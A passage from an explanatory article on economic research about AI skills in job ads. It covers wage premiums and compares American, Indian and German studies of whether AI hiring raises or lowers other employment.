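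But controlling for the width of the pay range probably removes much of the premium itself, because the width in yuan tends to grow with pay. A job at 10,000 to 15,000 yuan has a range of 5,000, and a job at 20,000 to 30,000 has a range of 10,000, though the top is 50% above the bottom in both. Comparing only ads with equally wide ranges is therefore close to comparing only ads with equal pay, so any premium will look small.

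Xiang's other results support this objection. AI ads offered 0.406 log points more at the bottom of the pay range and 0.447 more at the top, or about 50% and 56%. If wide ranges had created the premium, it should nearly vanish at the bottom, which extra width can't push up. Relative to pay, the range was only slightly wider. Within four broader bands of width, the premium was still 0.11 to 0.16 log points. A fairer test would control for width as a percentage of pay. The 1.1% is a poor guide to the value of AI skills, but the larger Chinese figures aren't a good one either, since they don't compare ads from the same firm.

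Pay-transparency laws have since changed which American job ads state pay. Koll and colleagues began their wage analysis in 2020 because pay coverage improved so much as states adopted these laws. The 2021 article covers earlier years, when the ads with pay came mostly from employers that chose to disclose it, whereas later samples include many employers that were required to. A difference between the article's premium and one from the 2020s could therefore come partly from the different mix of employers rather than a change in the value of AI skills.

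## Whether AI hiring goes with more jobs or fewer

"The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market" (2021) measures employers' demand for workers with AI skills. It does not estimate what happened to the other workers at those firms, which matters far more for total employment because more than 99% of ads in 2019 named no AI skill. If a firm with 1,000 ads doubles its AI ads from 5 to 10, a fall of about 0.5% in its other ads cancels the gain.

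Studies of this second question using job ads collected by the same company reached opposite answers. Babina and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI grew faster. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, the journal version of *AI and Jobs*, found that workplaces suited to AI cut hiring for non-AI jobs.

### How AI could raise or lower hiring

AI can take over work that people used to do, which lowers hiring. It can also cut a firm's costs and prices, so that the firm sells more and needs more people for the rest of the work. Acemoglu and colleagues combine the two effects in a formula for a workplace where AI fully replaces people in some tasks:

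change in non-AI jobs = [−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π] × exposure

Exposure is the share of the work that AI can now do, and π is the average cost saving in those tasks. ρ is how much of a cost saving the firm passes on in its prices, and ε is how strongly sales respond to price. The −1 represents displacement, and the rest represents the boost from lower prices.

Suppose AI can do 10% of a claims office's work at a 30% saving. The office passes the whole saving on to customers (ρ = 1), and each 1% price cut raises sales by 3% (ε = 3). Jobs then change by [−1 + 2 × 0.3] × 10%, or −4%. They would increase only if ε were above about 4.3. The formula leaves out AI that helps people do their existing tasks better and AI that lets a firm sell something new. Either could raise hiring without displacing anyone.

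### Firms that hired for AI grew

Babina and colleagues used résumés to track the share of each listed firm's US staff who worked in AI. They compared the change in this share from 2010 to 2018 with the firm's growth, for 1,052 firms outside the technology sector, controlling for industry, location, and each firm's initial size, cash and age. At firms where the AI share rose by one standard deviation more, employment grew about 18 percentage points more and sales grew 20 points more.

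That is a lot of growth to associate with such a small group of workers, and few firms made a change of this size. At the median listed firm the AI share of staff did not rise, and at the 90th percentile it rose by only 0.35 percentage points. The paper cautions that a firm should not expect such growth just from hiring AI workers.

Firms that increased their AI staff had not been growing faster than other firms beforehand, and their sales grew faster only two to three years afterward. Growth is therefore less likely to have caused the AI hiring, even though expanding firms have more money to experiment.

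The paper also uses firms' earlier ties to universities strong in AI research as an instrument, meaning something that shifts a firm's AI hiring for reasons unrelated to how well the firm is doing. Suppose two similar insurers recruited from different universities before 2010, and one of those universities happened to be strong in AI research. Once companies began competing for AI graduates, the insurer with ties to that university could hire them more easily. Babina and colleagues found that the extra AI hiring predicted by such ties was also associated with faster growth. The result held when they accounted for the universities' overall ranking and general strength in computer science, though the ties may have brought other, unmeasured advantages.

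The growth seems to have come from new products. Firms that invested in AI gained more trademarks and product patents. Their sales per worker did not change, which fits with employment rising about as much as sales. Their total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used, did not change either. In the smallest third of firms, AI investment had no detectable link with employment once the controls were included.

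The 2020 companion paper offers weaker support. Alekseeva and colleagues compared the averages of 1,302 listed firms for 2010–2011 with their averages for 2017–2018. A one-point rise in the AI share of a firm's ads went with about 0.85% more sales and 2.3% more capital spending. The estimate for employment was 0.05%, with a standard error of 0.47, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sales per worker also rose with the AI share in this comparison, but not in a year-by-year analysis of a larger sample of 4,868 firms. Neither analysis found a clear link between the AI share and total factor productivity.

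The lack of an employment effect is weaker evidence against job growth than it seems, because the regression controls for the growth of a firm's assets. A retailer that expands thanks to AI will probably open stores as well as hire staff. Comparing it only with firms whose assets grew just as fast removes much of that expansion from the estimate.

When Alekseeva and colleagues separated ads for managers, IT staff and everyone else, a rise in the share of management ads asking for AI skills predicted growth in market value and, less firmly, in sales. A rise in the share among IT ads predicted neither.

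They suggest that managers have to reorganize a firm before it benefits from AI, and give two examples from Barcelona. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* used AI to predict how many copies each newsstand would sell, and cut its costs within a quarter. The football club FC Barcelona used AI to predict demand for each match, but it also needed a central market where members could resell their tickets. The explanation is plausible, but a firm already expanding into AI products would also advertise for managers who understand AI, and the paper has no instrument to separate the two explanations.

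### Workplaces exposed to AI advertised fewer other jobs

Acemoglu and colleagues used AI exposure, which measures how far a workplace's tasks overlap with what AI can do, whether or not anyone there uses it. They took occupation scores from three existing indices:

- Felten, Raj and Seamans asked online workers how relevant nine areas of AI progress, such as image recognition, were to 52 human abilities. They then scored each occupation by the abilities it requires.
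- Webb measured the overlap between the text of AI patents and descriptions of each occupation's work.
- Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock rated how suitable tasks were for machine learning, including tasks that it could not yet do.

The scores then combine into one figure for each workplace, defined as all of a firm's ads in one local labor market:

exposure of a workplace = sum over occupations of (occupation's share of the workplace's ads in 2010–2012 × occupation's AI score)

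If half of an office's early ads were for accounting jobs, which score 0.8, and half were for janitorial jobs, which score 0.2, the office's exposure is 0.5. The early mix of jobs is useful because AI had barely begun to change it.

The sample contained roughly a million workplaces and left out the sectors that mostly supply AI. On the first index, a workplace whose exposure was one standard deviation higher increased its AI ads by about 16% more between 2010–2012 and 2016–2018, while its other ads grew about 14% less. With controls for industry, location and firm size, the gap in other ads was about 12%. Between workplaces of the same firm, it was about 5%. Almost all of the gap appeared after 2014, when AI hiring was starting to grow quickly.

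The timing supports an AI explanation, and controlling for exposure to ordinary software barely changed the results. However, the decline was similar but less stable with Webb's index, and there was no consistent decline with the third. Acemoglu and colleagues expected this of the third index because it concerns future abilities and also predicts AI hiring poorly.

The decline also overlaps with the dip in Burning Glass postings between 2015 and 2017. The dip wouldn't bias the comparison if it affected all ads equally, but if it affected office jobs more than others, exposed workplaces would seem to have cut hiring when they hadn't.

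Acemoglu and colleagues estimated employment from job ads by assuming a fixed rate of staff turnover. They found that one standard deviation more exposure to AI was associated with about 7% lower non-AI employment by 2018. This estimate compares more exposed workplaces with less exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that total employment fell. They detected no effect on employment in whole occupations or industries, though their industry data stop in 2016, early in the surge of AI hiring.

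### The Indian results

Copestake and colleagues combined exposure with actual AI hiring. They used service-sector ads from India's largest job site and compared 2010–2012 with 2017–2019 at nearly 25,000 workplaces, each consisting of a firm's ads in one city. A talented manager might both hire AI staff and expand the business, so a simple comparison could mislead. They therefore used exposure as an instrument, in two steps:

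1. Predict the growth in a workplace's AI ads from its exposure, based on Webb's index and its early mix of jobs.
2. Relate the growth in its other ads to this predicted growth, ignoring AI hiring that exposure does not predict.

They estimate that 1% faster growth in AI ads lowered growth in non-AI ads by 3.6 percentage points and growth in median non-AI pay offers by 2.6 points. The losses in ads were greatest for managers and professionals, especially engineers.

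The 3.6 is startlingly large partly because exposure raised AI hiring in India so little. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure raised AI ads by only 1.9%. Combined with the 3.6, that implies the same increase in exposure lowered other ads by about 7%, and the method divides the 7% by the 1.9%. A similar calculation by Acemoglu and colleagues for the United States implies that 10% more AI hiring goes with 3% less other hiring, whereas the Indian estimate implies 36% less.

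The division is valid only if exposure affects other hiring solely through AI hiring. A call center that buys a finished chatbot breaks this condition, since it needs fewer agents but posts no AI ads. The method then attributes the lost jobs to AI hiring elsewhere. The Indian result is therefore better evidence that exposed workplaces cut their hiring than of how many other ads each AI ad replaces.

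In another test, which did not use the instrument, Copestake and colleagues matched workplaces that started hiring for AI with similar ones that never did. Ads for non-AI jobs fell in the first year after adoption and fell further over the next two. But they found no statistically significant effect on hiring or employment across whole districts.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Measure of AI | Units compared | Years | Result |
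|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | AI staff, from résumés | Listed US firms | 2010–2018 | More employment |
| Alekseeva and colleagues | AI share of ads | Listed US firms | 2010–2018 | More sales, no clear link with employment |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Exposure | US workplaces | 2010–2018 | Fewer non-AI ads |
| Copestake and colleagues | AI ads, predicted from exposure | Indian service workplaces | 2010–2019 | Fewer non-AI ads |

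Acemoglu and colleagues say their findings may differ from those of Babina and colleagues because they studied exposure to AI instead of observed adoption. Their paper supports this explanation by showing that a workplace's AI hiring is positively related to its other hiring overall. The relationship is negative only for the AI hiring that exposure predicts, and exposure accounts for 1.6% of the variation in AI hiring. Most of the rest has other sources, possibly including a workplace's growth prospects.

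The two papers could therefore both be right about different uses of AI. A bank that automates its loan checks contributes to the negative estimate, while one that hires AI staff to build a new trading platform contributes to the positive one. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss AI used to launch new products. The instrument based on university ties identifies firms that could easily recruit AI talent, whatever they used it for, while the one based on exposure identifies workplaces where AI could do the existing work.

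This doesn't resolve everything, because the Indian comparison of adopters with non-adopters used observed AI hiring and still found a decline. Indian service firms may have used AI more for automation, or matching adopters with non-adopters may have removed differences in growth prospects that make the simple American link positive.

Whether a study measures firms or workplaces could matter too. An insurer might close an exposed claims office in one city and open a larger product team in another, so the firm would grow even though that workplace lost jobs. But this probably explains little of the conflict, since Acemoglu and colleagues got broadly similar results when they grouped the ads by firm. The kind of firm may matter more, because their data include private companies, while the evidence for growth comes from listed companies, mainly the larger ones. Listed companies can also add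 staff by buying other firms, which moves existing jobs rather than creating new ones.

None of these studies assigned AI to firms at random, so each causal claim depends on its instrument or controls. An effect on one firm also may not hold for the whole economy, because a firm that grows with AI may take customers from rivals that then shrink. Babina and colleagues found that industries investing more in AI gained employment overall, but they counted only listed firms. The broader American and Indian comparisons showed no clear effect on employment, which isn't surprising because at most about one job ad in a hundred listed AI skills in that period.

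### Gains and losses among workers

More recent evidence from Germany suggests that an average effect near zero can hide gains for some workers and losses for others. Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025), in *AI in Demand*, linked job ads to administrative records of individual workers from 2017 to 2023. They measured how workers' earnings and days in work changed when more ads for their occupation and area asked for AI skills. To avoid mistaking the effects of a local boom for those of AI demand, they used national demand as an instrument, which for an accountant in Hamburg means AI demand in ads for accountants elsewhere in Germany.

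One study found no robust effect on the average worker. But when the share of ads asking for AI skills doubled, experts (people in the most complex jobs) earned about 0.65% more, or roughly €400 a year. Other workers earned up to 0.3% less. Experts make up only 16% of full-time workers, so their gains have little effect on the average.

Differences between earnings groups were larger. After the same doubling, the lowest-paid tenth worked eight fewer days a year and earned 3.9% less, while some higher-paid groups earned up to 2.5% more. Storm and colleagues call these last estimates suggestive.

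The study also found that where demand for AI skills rose, other requirements in job ads shifted away from manual work and toward analytic work and dealing with people. Workers whose jobs gained such tasks earned up to 0.8% more. But in the occupations that rely most on analytic skill, such as software development, AI seemed to replace part of the analytic work. Experts gained more in jobs with a wider mix of tasks, such as accounting, or with a lot of personal contact, such as sales.

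The gains for German experts and the losses for Indian managers and professionals can both be true, because the German study follows people and the Indian study counts openings. A firm can pay its current experts more and still advertise for fewer new ones.

The American and Indian results, and most of the German study period, predate the spread of generative AI, which took off after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AI hiring is now a poorer guide to AI use because many firms can buy access to a model without advertising any AI jobs. Exposure scores based on what AI could do in the 2010s are also out of date, and Acemoglu and colleagues warn that their findings don't predict the effects of later systems.
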